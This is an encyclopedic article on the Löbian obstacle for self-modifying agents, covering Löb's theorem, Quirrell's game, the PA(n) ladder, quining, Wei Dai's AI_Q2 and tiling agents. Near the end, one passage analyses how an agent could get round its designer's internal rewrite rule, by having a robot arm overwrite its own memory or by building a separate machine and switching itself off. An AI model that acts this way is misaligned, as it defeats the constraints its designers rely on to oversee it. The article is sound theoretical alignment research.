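# Early attempts to get around Löb's theorem in toy models of self-modifying agents

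## The barrier, and the toy game used to study it

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of self-modifying artificial agents. It arises for an agent that acts only when it has a proof that the action is acceptable. One action open to the agent is making a successor, a program that it builds or rewrites itself into and that then chooses in its place. The agent draws its proofs from a fixed mathematical theory. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 seems to imply that, if this theory is consistent, the agent can approve only successors that use weaker theories than its own. A line of self-improving programs would then lose mathematical strength with each improvement and would have to stop after finitely many.

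Researchers began to study the obstacle in small formal models in 2012, many of them at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until 2013. They got the question from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, who spoke about it at the 2011 Singularity Summit. *Official videos from the Singularity Summit*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists the talk as *Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Fallenstein (2012), in *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, quotes its central question of how to build an AI that could rewrite itself completely "without decreasing the amount of trust it had in math" each time. In *So you want to save the world*, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, described the problem as one for decision theory. He wrote that an agent considering a radical change to its own decision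 mechanism needs some assurance that its expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) will not fall, and that Yudkowsky had argued that current theories run into trouble with Löb's theorem here.

The problem was older than the talk. Commenters on *AI reflection problem*, a LessWrong post about it, cited a thread on the SL4 mailing list from about seven years earlier. They also compared the problem with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that follows a mediocre strategy while searching for a proof that replacing its whole source code would bring higher utility.

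### Peano arithmetic and provability

Most of the work uses Peano arithmetic (PA) as its base theory. PA is the standard set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms describe how zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication behave. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is a schema, meaning an infinite list of axioms, with one for each formula that can express a property.

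The sentences of PA are only about numbers, but a fixed code can assign a number to every finite string of symbols, including every sentence and every proof. Checking a proof is also mechanical. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, shows how to use these facts to construct a formula of arithmetic that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof of the sentence coded by the second. Putting "there is a number x such that" in front of this formula gives a provability statement, a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when a given theory has a proof of a given sentence C. It is usually written □C, with the theory specified when the discussion involves more than one.

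□C is a sentence inside arithmetic, which the theory may or may not be able to prove. It is easily confused with the claim, made from outside the theory, that the theory proves C.

Provability statements let arithmetic express claims about its own reliability. A theory is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, where ⊥ is some plainly false sentence such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses this. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property than consistency. No single sentence of arithmetic can express soundness, because arithmetic has no formula that picks out its own true sentences. We can instead write down the soundness schema, which contains the axiom □C → C ("if this theory proves C, then C") for every sentence C.

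An agent that acts on proofs can use this schema to reason about its successor. Suppose the agent knows that its successor will press a button only after proving that the button is harmless. If the successor uses the agent's own theory, the agent can establish □(the button is harmless) for any button the successor will press. To conclude from this that the button is harmless, the agent needs the schema.

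### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory at least as strong as PA, and let □C mean that C is provable in T. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □C → C, then T already proves C. The axiom □C → C is therefore available only when T can prove C without it, so it is never available where it would be useful.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H. Löb showed in 1955 that it does. His argument also showed that PA proves every sentence C for which it can prove □C → C.

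The proof uses three conditions on the box:

- P1. If T proves A, then T proves □A. A proof is a finite object, and T can check it by calculation.
- P2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, one can join them and add B as a last line.
- P3. T proves □A → □□A. This is P1 carried out inside T. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, the details take about a dozen pages.

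It also uses the diagonal lemma, which provides self-reference. For any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence S such that T proves that S is equivalent to F applied to S's code number. Taking F(x) to be "if T proves the sentence with code x, then C" gives a sentence S that amounts to "if T proves S, then C".

Assume now that T proves □C → C. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → C), by the diagonal lemma.
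2. S → (□S → C), which is half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → C)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □S → □(□S → C), from line 3 by P2.
5. □S → (□□S → □C), from line 4 by P2 again.
6. □S → □□S, which is P3.
7. □S → □C, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □C → C, the assumption.
9. □S → C, from lines 7 and 8.
10. S, because line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □S, from line 10 by P1.
12. C, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any C, including false ones. The assumption is first used at line 8, and from there the conclusion follows in four steps. The textbook chapter compares the argument with Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we assume the sentence is true, it follows that Santa Claus exists. Deriving this proves the sentence, so Santa Claus exists. The paradox doesn't arise in arithmetic because arithmetic has no truth predicate. But arithmetic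 does have a provability predicate, and if T contained even one direction of the link between provability and truth for a false sentence C, namely "if C is provable, then C", T would prove C by the same reasoning.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥. This is equivalent by propositional logic to □⊥ → ⊥, so T proves ⊥ by Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of C. A theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent.

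A theory can be consistent without being sound. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute the axiom □⊥, where the box means provability in PA, so adding this axiom to PA gives a consistent theory. But the axiom is false. An agent that used the enlarged theory would never contradict itself, but it would still act on a falsehood, so consistency alone is not enough in general for a successor's theory.

A consistent theory T proves an instance □C → C of its own soundness schema exactly when it proves C, so the instance adds nothing. If T proved every instance, it would prove every sentence, including ⊥. Adding the soundness schema for T to T to form a new, stronger theory is harmless, and the toy models build on this.

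### Quirrell's game

Fallenstein (2012), in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, turned Yudkowsky's question into a game against Professor Quirrell, a character from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The player begins with a score of one. Quirrell shows the player the source code of a program, and the player then has three moves:

- take winnings, which ends the game and pays out the score;
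- double down, which doubles the score and starts another round;
- self-destruct, which ends the game and forfeits everything.

In the second round Quirrell again presents a program, but the program from the first round now chooses among the same three moves instead of the player. If it doubles down, the program it was just shown controls the third round, and so on. Quirrell will cause a self-destruction if he can. The player must therefore accept only programs that do not self-destruct and that accept only programs meeting these same two conditions, and so on indefinitely.

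Fallenstein's definition of safety makes "without end" precise by counting steps. A program p is safe for n steps if no chain of at most n accepted programs, starting with p, ends in self-destruction. Formally, this means there is no number m from 1 to n, and no list of programs p₀, p₁, …, pₘ with p₀ = p, such that each program up to pₘ₋₂ doubles down on the next one and pₘ₋₁ self-destructs when it sees pₘ. A program is safe if it is safe for n steps for every n.

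A program that always takes its winnings is safe. A program that always doubles down is safe for one step, since it never self-destructs, but not for two, because Quirrell can give it a program that self-destructs immediately. In general, a program is safe for n+1 steps exactly when it never self-destructs and every program it accepts is safe for n steps. PA can express all this because arithmetic can describe how programs run.

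Nobody can write a player that accepts all the safe programs and no others. For any computer program M, Quirrell could offer a program that runs M for as many steps as the length of its own input, self-destructs if M has halted by then, and otherwise takes its winnings. That program is safe if and only if M runs forever, and no general procedure can determine which programs run forever. A good player can therefore at best accept a large and interesting class of safe programs. Fallenstein cared about the class of the player's own variants, such as the same program with a longer search or faster code.

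The game models one part of self-modification, telling safe rewrites from unsafe ones, where an unsafe rewrite stands for one that would eventually destroy the agent's values. It leaves out the comparison of expected value before and after a rewrite. In the game, every safe program is equally good, and the right response to a safe offer is always to double down. A real agent would also have to ask whether the new program was better than the old one, and it would do other things in the world besides choosing successors. Fallenstein acknowledged these simplifications and was unsure whether an idea that worked in the game would still work with expected utility.

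### The theories PA(n) and the programs AI(n)

The natural first attempt at a player uses a sequence of theories. PA(0) is PA, and PA(n+1) is PA(n) plus the soundness schema for PA(n), which consists of the axiom "if PA(n) proves C, then C" for every C. Löb's theorem does not rule out these axioms, because they assert the soundness of the previous theory in the sequence, not of the theory that contains them. If PA is sound, every PA(n) is sound too, since each step adds only true axioms.

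For each n there is a program AI(n). Shown a program p, it looks through the first theorems of PA(n), up to an enormous but finite limit. If one of them is "p is safe", it doubles down. Otherwise it takes its winnings. (Fallenstein sets the limit at 3^^^3, a number in Knuth's arrow notation for repeated exponentiation that is far too large to write out in digits. The exact value does not matter, but having some limit ensures that the program always reaches a decision.)

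Suppose AI(7) is in control and Quirrell shows it AI(6). PA(7) proves that AI(6) is safe, and the proof is short:

1. The code of AI(6) contains no instruction to self-destruct.
2. If AI(6) doubles down on a program p, then PA(6) proves "p is safe". This follows from reading the code.
3. If PA(6) proves "p is safe", then p is safe. This comes from the axioms that PA(7) has and PA(6) lacks.
4. So AI(6) never self-destructs and accepts only safe programs, and is therefore safe itself.

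The third step has to hold for all p at once, and in this game the consistency of PA(6) is enough to establish it. If PA(6) proved that p is safe but p were unsafe, there would be a finite chain of programs ending in self-destruction. PA(6) could verify that chain by computation, so it would also prove that p is unsafe, making it inconsistent. PA(7) rules this out because one of its added axioms, the one with ⊥ for C, is the statement that PA(6) is consistent.

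The argument doesn't depend on which programs AI(6) actually accepts or how far it searches. AI(7) finds the proof well within its limit and doubles down.

A friendly Quirrell could let a player profit from this for a while. For example, the player might submit AI(3), and Quirrell might offer AI(2), AI(1) and AI(0) in turn, then a second copy of AI(0).

| Round | In control | Offered | Outcome of the search | Move | Score |
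|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI(3) | AI(2) | PA(3) proof of safety | double down | 2 |
| 2 | AI(2) | AI(1) | PA(2) proof of safety | double down | 4 |
| 3 | AI(1) | AI(0) | PA(1) proof of safety | double down | 8 |
| 4 | AI(0) | AI(0) | no proof within the limit | take winnings | 8 |

AI(0) can still accept some programs, such as the one that always takes its winnings, but it cannot accept another program of its own kind. Starting from AI(1000) instead of AI(3) would only postpone the same ending to the 1,001st round.

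The refusal in the last row happens at every level. If Quirrell shows AI(7) a copy of AI(7), the first two steps of the argument still hold. The code contains no self-destruction, and if AI(7) doubles down on p, then PA(7) proves "p is safe". The third step would now require PA(7) to prove, for every p, that if PA(7) proves "p is safe", then p is safe. It cannot prove this for a program B that self-destructs whatever it is shown. PA(7) proves that B is unsafe, since the proof only has to trace one run of B. If PA(7) also proved the third step for B, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that B is safe. PA(7) would then be inconsistent, and an agent that relied on it could hand control to B.

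PA(7) does prove that AI(7) is safe, by brute force. AI(7) examines only finitely many theorems, so it accepts only finitely many programs, and PA(7) could list them all and prove each one safe. But writing such a proof requires going through AI(7)'s entire search, so the proof should lie far beyond the theorems that AI(7) examines. Fallenstein sets proofs by simulation aside for this reason. With a search limit, then, the obstacle concerns short general proofs. An argument about AI(7) that works like the four steps about AI(6) is still needed, and Löb's theorem blocks the third step.

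Löb's theorem does not rule out every route to self-approval. One can use quining, which means writing a program that can refer to its own source code, to make a player that simply recognises copies of itself. Fallenstein thought this was of limited interest and asked for a program that uses general reasoning, as the AI(n) do, and can still recognise an indefinitely long sequence of its own variants as safe. Fallenstein's candidate uses a single constant, K, in place of the level n.

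### Why longer ladders also run out

The ladder can be extended beyond the finite levels. Let PA(ω) be the union of all the PA(n), and let AI(ω) be the corresponding program. For every n, PA(ω) contains the soundness schema for PA(n), so AI(ω) will accept AI(n) for any finite n, such as AI(1,000,000). But it has to accept a program at some particular finite level, and each later successor must be at a lower level than the one before, so the sequence still ends after finitely many steps.

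Logicians can continue past ω with PA(ω+1), PA(ω+2) and so on, using the ordinals, which extend counting beyond the infinite. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes a similar chain for ZFC, the standard set theory, in which each theory adds the statement that the theories before it are consistent. The chain continues past ω+ω to a much larger limit called the Church–Kleene ordinal. Every theory below that limit still has a mechanically checkable list of axioms, so it cannot prove its own consistency.

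Each agent has to hand control to a program at a specific lower level, and every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so any line of successors must end. The agents can still make the line as long as they like. An agent at level ω+ω might choose a successor at ω+5, which has five handovers before it reaches ω, and the program at ω might then choose a successor at level one trillion.

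The sequence of agents also gets weaker on the way down, which matters even if it never reaches the bottom. For example, let D be a program in the game that searches every string no longer than the program it is given, self-destructs if one of those strings is a PA proof of 0 = 1, and takes its winnings otherwise. D is safe if and only if PA is consistent. PA(1) proves in a line or two that PA is consistent, so AI(1) accepts D. AI(0) rejects D, and by Gödel's theorem, raising its search limit would not help.

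Goodstein sequences are the usual example from ordinary mathematics. Each starts with a number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also written in powers of 2, and so on all the way up. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in powers of 3 in the same way, and the process repeats with the base going up by 1 at each step. The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 starts 4, 26, 41, 60 and reaches 0 only after a number of steps that has more than 120 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this, although for each particular starting number PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0.

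PA(1) can prove Goodstein's theorem if its soundness schema covers formulas with a free variable, as Fallenstein's wording ("for all formulas") allows. The schema then includes the axiom that, for every n, if PA proves C(n), then C(n). PA can prove that, for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0. With the extra axiom, PA(1) can therefore prove that the sequence reaches 0 for every n. On this reading, the line of successors loses the ability to prove Goodstein's theorem at the last step, from PA(1) to PA.

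If the schema covers only complete sentences, without variables, the claim fails for every PA(n). Each added axiom has the form □C → C. If PA proves C, the axiom adds nothing new, and if PA does not, the axiom follows from the true statement that no number codes a proof of C. Adding true statements that no number has a given checkable property never allows a theory to prove that a process always ends if the process can run longer than every bound the theory could already establish. Goodstein sequences can run longer than every bound that PA can establish. The consistency of PA is a statement of the same form, so adding it does not suffice either. The difference between the two readings of the schema does not matter in Quirrell's game, because if a program is unsafe, some finite chain shows it. It would matter for an agent whose goals involve processes that must eventually finish.

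### What an agent should be able to do

The game shows whether a program gets past a copy of itself. It does not define a satisfactory solution, and a program can get past the copy in ways that nobody would want in a real agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, tried to set a standard. The paper presents work they refined with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012 and developed further at another in April 2013. They use "tiling" to mean an agent's approval of successors built like itself, repeated without limit, as a single tile can repeat across a floor. They distinguish four tests, and a design may pass some and fail others.

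Indefinitely tiling trust requires that each agent in an endless sequence can approve its successor without the successors' mathematics ever becoming weaker than some fixed level. The programs AI(n) don't meet this requirement, as the table above shows for AI(3). A design would meet it if every successor could use everything in PA and approve another successor that could do the same.

Reflectively coherent quantified belief requires that if an agent can prove that it would prove φ(n) for each number n, it also accepts that φ(n) holds for all n. PA fails this requirement on Goodstein sequences. It proves that, for every starting number, it can prove that the sequence ends, but it does not prove that all the sequences end. Theories higher on the ladder fix this case but fail on others like it. For example, PA(7) proves that for every n it can prove "n does not code a contradiction in PA(7)",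 because if some n did code one, PA(7) would prove everything, including that sentence. But it cannot prove that no n codes a contradiction in PA(7).

Reflective trust concerns the agent's attitude to its own conclusions. Suppose the agent's log records a proof that a certain valve is safe to open, but the agent has since deleted the proof to save memory. Opening the valve would be reasonable. However, an agent confined to PA can at best infer □(the valve is safe) from a reliable log, and must prove again that the valve is safe before it may act.

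Naturalistic trust extends the same attitude to things outside the agent. If a machine in the next room runs the same proof-checker as one of the agent's own subroutines, the agent should trust the machine's proofs as much as the subroutine's. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* thought that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine falls short here. When it rewrites itself, it compares the new design directly with the old one, which avoids some of the Löbian difficulties. But the programs it is willing to rewrite itself into then differ from those it is willing to build and be replaced by through other means, even though the result in the world might be the same.

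Yudkowsky also proposed that an agent must be able to approve a successor without foreseeing its exact actions. He called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had argued that an author cannot say exactly what a character much cleverer than the author would do. In a comment on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, he gave the formal version from the April 2013 workshop: "The actions and sensor values of the offspring should not appear outside of quantifiers." The parent may prove that every action the successor takes will have a certain property, but it may not rely on proving which action the successor will take in response to a particular observation.

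Yudkowsky argues for the principle by counting cases. A parent that reasons case by case has to consider every combination of what the successor might sense, what it might do and what state the world might be in. With twenty on/off sensors, ten possible actions and a thousand states of the world, there are more than ten billion cases, and each further sensor doubles the number. A parent with a fixed amount of computing power can therefore check only successors far smaller than itself (logarithmically smaller, according to Yudkowsky). He cared about the reverse case, in which an agent builds another with the same goals but more memory and a faster processor. If the parent could work out the successor's every move in advance, the successor would not be smarter than the parent.

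The four-step proof that AI(6) is safe satisfies the principle because it refers to whatever programs AI(6) may accept without specifying any of them. The brute-force proof that AI(7) is safe violates the principle because it lists everything that AI(7) will ever accept.

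## Accepting successors by comparing their code with one's own

The simplest player that doubles down when shown a copy of itself, here called AIQ, uses no proofs. It compares the program that Quirrell shows it with its own source code, doubles down if the two texts are identical, and otherwise takes its winnings. AIQ obtains its source code by quining. It stores a template of itself with one gap, and when it runs, it fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, which yields the complete source. The diagonal lemma produces self-referring sentences in the same way.

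AIQ is safe because its code contains no instruction to self-destruct and it hands control only to copies of itself. The score doubles every round for as long as Quirrell keeps offering copies.

Adding a blank space after the last line of AIQ leaves the stored template unchanged, so the altered program makes the same choices as AIQ on every input. AIQ still rejects it because the texts differ. Fallenstein wanted a player that would still do something useful if its offers came from an AI's own untrusted module for proposing rewrites. Such a module would be useless under a rule that approves only the program already running.

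### Looser tests of sameness

A program can instead accept an offered replacement if it finds a proof, in some theory, that the two make the same choice on every input. This rule accepts the version with the extra space, as well as faster or shorter versions whose equivalence has a short enough proof. The program also accepts itself at once, since the equivalence is trivial. If the theory is sound, the rule is safe, because every later program behaves like the first one, which never self-destructs.

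An agent that accepts only successors equivalent to itself can never change its behaviour. It rejects a version that searches twice as far for proofs, because that version will accept some programs that the original misses. It may also reject a version that quines its own new text, because that version looks for proofs of equivalence to itself rather than to the original.

A commenter on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* proposed a more general scheme based on "cliques". It uses a computable test e that two programs pass only if they behave identically. For example, e could check whether their texts are identical, or identical after deleting blank spaces at the end. The program clique_e doubles down on any program that passes test e when compared with clique_e, and takes its winnings otherwise. In the first round, the player accepts a program if the player can prove that it is equivalent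 to clique_e for some suitable e.

Each clique_e is safe for the same reason as AIQ. The player can choose among many cliques in the first round, but not afterwards. If Quirrell opens with the clique for textual identity, the player accepts, and from then on it accepts only exact copies. The commenter claimed that the player gets the maximum payoff as long as Quirrell "remains cooperative", which here means keeping to the clique he started with.

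Another suggestion in the thread was that the player accept only programs written for a particular interpreter, one that has no self-destruct instruction and takes the winnings whenever it sees a program in any other form. Programs inside the interpreter could vary freely, so better decision-makers could evolve there. Fallenstein replied that such a player would probably reject whatever Quirrell showed it in the first round. The game was meant to be about judging programs that don't arrive in a convenient form.

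### Wei Dai's AI_Q2

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and a regular contributor to LessWrong, found a rule that compares programs without requiring them to be equivalent. For each n there is a program AI_Q2(n). Shown a program p, it looks through the first n^^^n theorems of PA(n) for this one:

The program p does not self-destruct when shown any program q. If p doubles down on q, then AI_Q2(m) also doubles down on q for some m.

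AI_Q2 looks for a theorem whose statement contains AI_Q2's own code, so it has to recover that code by quining. If it finds the theorem, it doubles down on p. Otherwise it takes its winnings. The number m stands for a copy that may have a larger search limit and a stronger theory than the program now in control.

Suppose AI_Q2(3) is in control and Quirrell shows it AI_Q2(4). The code of AI_Q2(4) contains no self-destruction. If AI_Q2(4) doubles down on q, then some AI_Q2(m) doubles down on q, namely AI_Q2(4) itself. PA(3) proves this in a few lines, and the same proof works for AI_Q2(4^^^^4). AI_Q2 can therefore hand control to a program that uses a stronger proof system, whereas the earlier programs AI(n) could only hand it to one that used a weaker system, as from PA(7) to PA(6).

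| Program shown | Identical text (AIQ) | Provable equivalence | AI_Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Copy with a blank added at the end | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Same design with a larger search limit | no search limit to change | rejects | accepts |
| Program that always takes its winnings | rejects | rejects | accepts |

AI_Q2 is safe if every PA(n) is sound. When AI_Q2(n) accepts a program p, the theorem it found about p is true, so p never self-destructs, and p accepts only programs that some member of the AI_Q2 family would accept. If p accepts q, then some AI_Q2(m) would accept q, and the theorem it would have found about q is also true. So q never self-destructs, and it too accepts only programs that some member of the family would accept. The same argument applies to each later successor, for as many rounds as the game lasts.

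This proof needs more than consistency, which was enough for the programs AI(n). A version of AI_Q2 could use PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent if PA is, but it proves that PA proves everything, and therefore that some member of the family will eventually find a proof in favour of B, the program that always self-destructs. So the theory also supports a program that doubles down only on B. With a large enough search limit, the player would accept that program and lose everything two rounds later. This happens because the words "there is an m" let a false claim about some future search count in a program's favour.

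A commenter noticed that AI_Q2 also accepts AIQ, which follows from Löb's theorem. Let F be the sentence that AIQ passes AI_Q2's test. Since AIQ accepts only itself, F amounts to "some AI_Q2(m) accepts AIQ". Suppose PA(n) proves F. Then some AI_Q2(m) with a large enough search limit finds a proof of F and accepts AIQ, so F is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA(n), so PA(n) proves "if F is provable in PA(n), then F". By Löb's theorem, PA(n) proves F, and AI_Q2(n) accepts AIQ if n is large enough for the search to reach that proof.

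### Relative claims in place of soundness

AI(7) cannot accept itself because it would have to prove that whatever PA(7) proves safe is safe. AI_Q2 proves only that its successor will accept nothing that the family would reject, which does not imply that the family's own choices are good. One commenter described this as using relative consistency instead of consistency. Mathematicians do the same when they prove that adding the axiom of choice to set theory creates no new contradictions, without proving that set theory had none before. A person outside the game has to assume that the PA(n) are sound to argue that AI_Q2 is safe, but no program in the line needs that assumption.

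The thread also contains a claim that its author withdrew. A commenter had asked what AI_Q2 gained from the growing sequence PA(n), since a single trustworthy theory fixed in advance would work as well. Wei Dai agreed that the sequence perhaps gave only "an illusion of self-improvement", because no program in the line could go beyond PA(ω). If every member of the family instead uses PA(ω) and only the search limit varies, the question is whether these programs would also accept a version that uses a weaker theory T.

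The first answer was yes, on the grounds that a stronger theory proves everything a weaker one does. Someone then pointed out, and the answerer conceded, that the two versions look for proofs of different sentences, and a proof of one is not a proof of the other. Each version quines its own code, so the T version looks for a proof that p accepts only what the T family accepts, while the PA(ω) version looks for a proof that p accepts only what the PA(ω) family accepts.

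The objection shows that the argument fails, but the conclusion can still be proved with Löb's theorem, as long as PA(ω) can prove that it contains T. Let H be the sentence that the PA(ω) family accepts everything the T family accepts, where a family accepts something if its member with some search limit accepts it.

1. Assume that PA(ω) proves H, and let q be a program that the T family accepts.
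2. T then proves that q never self-destructs and accepts only what the T family accepts. PA(ω) contains T, so it proves this too.
3. Combining this with H, PA(ω) proves that q accepts only what the PA(ω) family accepts.
4. A PA(ω) program with a large enough limit finds that proof and accepts q. So H is true.

PA(ω) can carry out these steps, so it proves "if H is provable in PA(ω), then H". By Löb's theorem, it also proves H, so a PA(ω) program with a large enough search limit accepts the T version after all.

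Nothing similar works for stronger theories. Suppose a variant of the earlier program D self-destructs if it finds a contradiction in PA(ω) instead of PA. Set theory proves this program safe, so a version of AI_Q2 based on set theory would accept it. Neither PA(ω) nor any PA(n) can prove it safe, so the original family rejects the program and any successor that would accept it. A line of successors that begins with AI_Q2 can search further and further, but it will never use set theory, even if there are good reasons to.

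Fallenstein's doubts were about this restriction. Requiring that a successor do nothing the agent would not do seems limiting if the agent wants a successor better than itself. Fallenstein saw a possible answer in the parameter n. If the agents in a family come closer to maximising expected utility as n grows, a rule that allows any n might still lead to a sequence of better and better agents. Fallenstein gave no proof of either intuition and claimed little confidence in them.

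### Updateless decision theory and the child's strategy

Wei Dai then argued that updateless decision theory (UDT), which he had already proposed, handles successors in this way. In the version called UDT1.1, the agent chooses a complete map from possible inputs to outputs, rather than choosing an action separately for each situation as it arises. Every copy of the agent follows the same map.

His example is an AI that can either create a copy of itself and send it out into the world, or do nothing. An agent that reasons only from proofs cannot rule out that the copy will do something worse than nothing. For each possible map, UDT1.1 assumes that its own program implements that map and derives the resulting utility. Since the copy runs the same program, the assumption covers the copy as well. If a map has the AI build the copy and the copy water a field, the agent can derive that the field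 gets watered and compare this outcome with doing nothing, without a separate proof that the copy will behave well.

Yudkowsky replied that many kinds of system will trust a child if they know exactly what it will do in every relevant situation. Löb's theorem causes trouble when a parent has to trust a child without that knowledge, as it must when the child is smarter than itself. He later turned the need for such trust into the Vingean principle.

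The commenter who had proposed the cliques disputed this with a modified version of Quirrell's game. Quirrell now encrypts each program he offers, using a key f(n) that depends on the round number n and takes longer to compute in later rounds. A program in control at round n has a time limit of C₀ + C₁·T(n), where C₀ and C₁ are constants and T(n) is the time the fastest algorithm needs to compute f(n). This is enough time to decrypt the program it is offered. The opening program has only the time allowed for round 0, so in all but finitely many rounds it cannot compute the key and cannot work out how its successors will respond to the encrypted programs they receive.

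The clique rule still works if each program decrypts its input before comparing. The opening program has no access to the text that will be decrypted in round 50, but it can still prove that the program then in control will accept that text only if it passes the test. The commenter thought AI_Q2 would work here too. Another commenter suggested a program that takes the time limit as an input and spends nearly all of that time trying to prove that the next program is equivalent to itself. The same code then searches longer in later rounds.

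This is a good counterexample to the claim that a parent who recognises its own code in a child must foresee the child's moves. The parent knows the child's rule, which is also its own, but lacks the time to apply it to the child's inputs. However, the child is more capable only because it has more time, and Yudkowsky's worry still applies if a smarter child would need a different rule.

The counterexample also gives little support to UDT1.1, which evaluates whole maps from inputs to actions one at a time. An agent with twenty on/off sensors has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and with ten actions it would have to consider 10 to the power 1,048,576 maps. Wei Dai accepted that a real solution would have to be less "brute force". Yudkowsky later judged that UDT1.1 violates the Vingean principle and that AI_Q2 does not, since AI_Q2 reasons about a successor's choices only in general terms, though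 he objected to AI_Q2 for a different reason.

### Copies built out of outside parts

When Wei Dai posted AI_Q2, he asked which aspect of the real problem the game had left out. Yudkowsky answered that it was "the continuity of self-replacement with environmental action". In every quining approach that he and Herreshoff had considered, the agent used one procedure to decide whether to modify itself and another to decide how to act in the world.

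In Quirrell's game this makes no difference, because a program can affect later rounds only by handing over control. A real agent can also build things. Suppose a controller regulates a valve and may replace its own program with any program that passes a comparison test. It loads a faster version of itself into memory, and that version passes. It then considers building a second controller from spare transistors and running the same program on it. The test does not apply here, because the agent is not rewriting itself. The agent must instead prove that building the second controller will have good results, which requires showing that what the second controller proves is true, so the obstacle returns even though the same code would run in both cases.

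The objection became known as the naturalistic principle, which requires an agent to judge changes to itself by the same standard as its other actions. Yudkowsky argued that quining solutions draw an arbitrary boundary around the agent and give the processes inside it more mathematical trust than those outside. They also stop the agent from judging all its actions by their predicted consequences. He still thought quining was worth exploring.

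The same difficulty arises even without a successor. In Fallenstein's later post *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, an AI that uses PA comes across a theorem prover that also uses PA and sees a useful lemma on its display. A special clause could let the AI use the lemma by treating the output of any matching prover as its own. But if the AI is still deciding whether to build such a prover, there is no lemma on display yet. To predict that the prover will be useful, the AI has to argue that whatever the prover displays will be true, which is the soundness schema again.

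UDT1.1 does better here than AI_Q2 because its assumption about which map its program implements applies to every copy of the program, including one built from spare transistors. But it has this advantage only with copies and programs that it can prove equivalent to itself, and a prover can share the AI's theory without sharing its code. Wei Dai suggested that UDT might need no special case for modifying itself, but only if someone first solved logical uncertainty, the problem of how to reason about mathematical statements that one can neither prove nor refute.

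### Separate rules for rewriting and for acting

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper considers what happens if an agent openly uses one criterion for internal moves, which rewrite the agent, and another for external moves, which act on the world. Let G be the sentence that the agent's goal is achieved, let M(b) mean that the agent makes move b, and let □ stand for provability in the agent's theory T. One can write a rule of this kind as a condition C(b) that every move must meet:

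C(b) ↔ (b is external and □(M(b) → G)) or (b is internal and □(M(b) → every later move c meets C(c)))

The definition of C refers to C itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. Under C, the agent must have a proof that an external move achieves the goal before making it, or, for an internal move, a proof that the rewritten agent will go on obeying C.

Suppose the valve controller considers a rewrite that makes it faster and keeps the rule. By reading the new code, it can prove that every later move will meet C, so it knows that the new program will open the valve only after finding a proof that doing so achieves G. It would need the soundness schema to conclude that opening the valve will in fact achieve G, but the internal half of the rule does not require that conclusion, so the rule avoids the obstacle. A designer who believes that T is sound can add the missing step from outside and conclude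 that each approved rewrite preserves C, and therefore that each later external move comes with a correct proof that it achieves G.

The internal half is in one respect stricter than the external half. Suppose T proves that installing a fixed routine, which opens the valve whenever the pressure passes a certain point, achieves G. The internal half still forbids the rewrite, because the routine never looks for proofs and the agent therefore cannot show that the routine will obey C. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argue that an agent could get round its internal rule in such a case. The controller might direct a robot arm to overwrite its memory with the routine. Moving the arm is an external move, and the external half allows it because T proves that it achieves G.

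The argument holds for this routine and for any other successor whose good results T can prove directly. It fails for a successor that reasons as generally as the agent does, because Löb's theorem blocks the proof that the external half requires. The workaround therefore admits only successors that the agent could have approved without the internal rule. It does not endanger the goal, since the agent must first prove that the workaround achieves G. C only permits moves, so whether the controller would use the arm depends on how it chooses among them. It would have a reason to use the arm if the routine were faster or used fewer resources.

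The agent loses any assurance that its successors will keep to C, which was all that the internal half provided. The designer could try to prevent this by counting the arm's movement as internal, since it ends in a change to the agent's memory. But the controller could still build a separate machine that runs the routine, connect it to the valve and switch itself off. To block that, the designer would have to count building other machines as self-modification, and the internal rule would then govern much of what the agent does in the world.

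## Parametric polymorphism: proving safety for an unspecified number of steps

Fallenstein's own player for Quirrell's game searches for a proof about the program that Quirrell shows it, as the programs AI(n) do, but its theory has no fixed level. The theory contains an extra constant, K, which may stand for any natural number. The player accepts a program if it finds a proof that the program is safe for K steps. The player doesn't look for copies of itself and has no special rule for rewrites.

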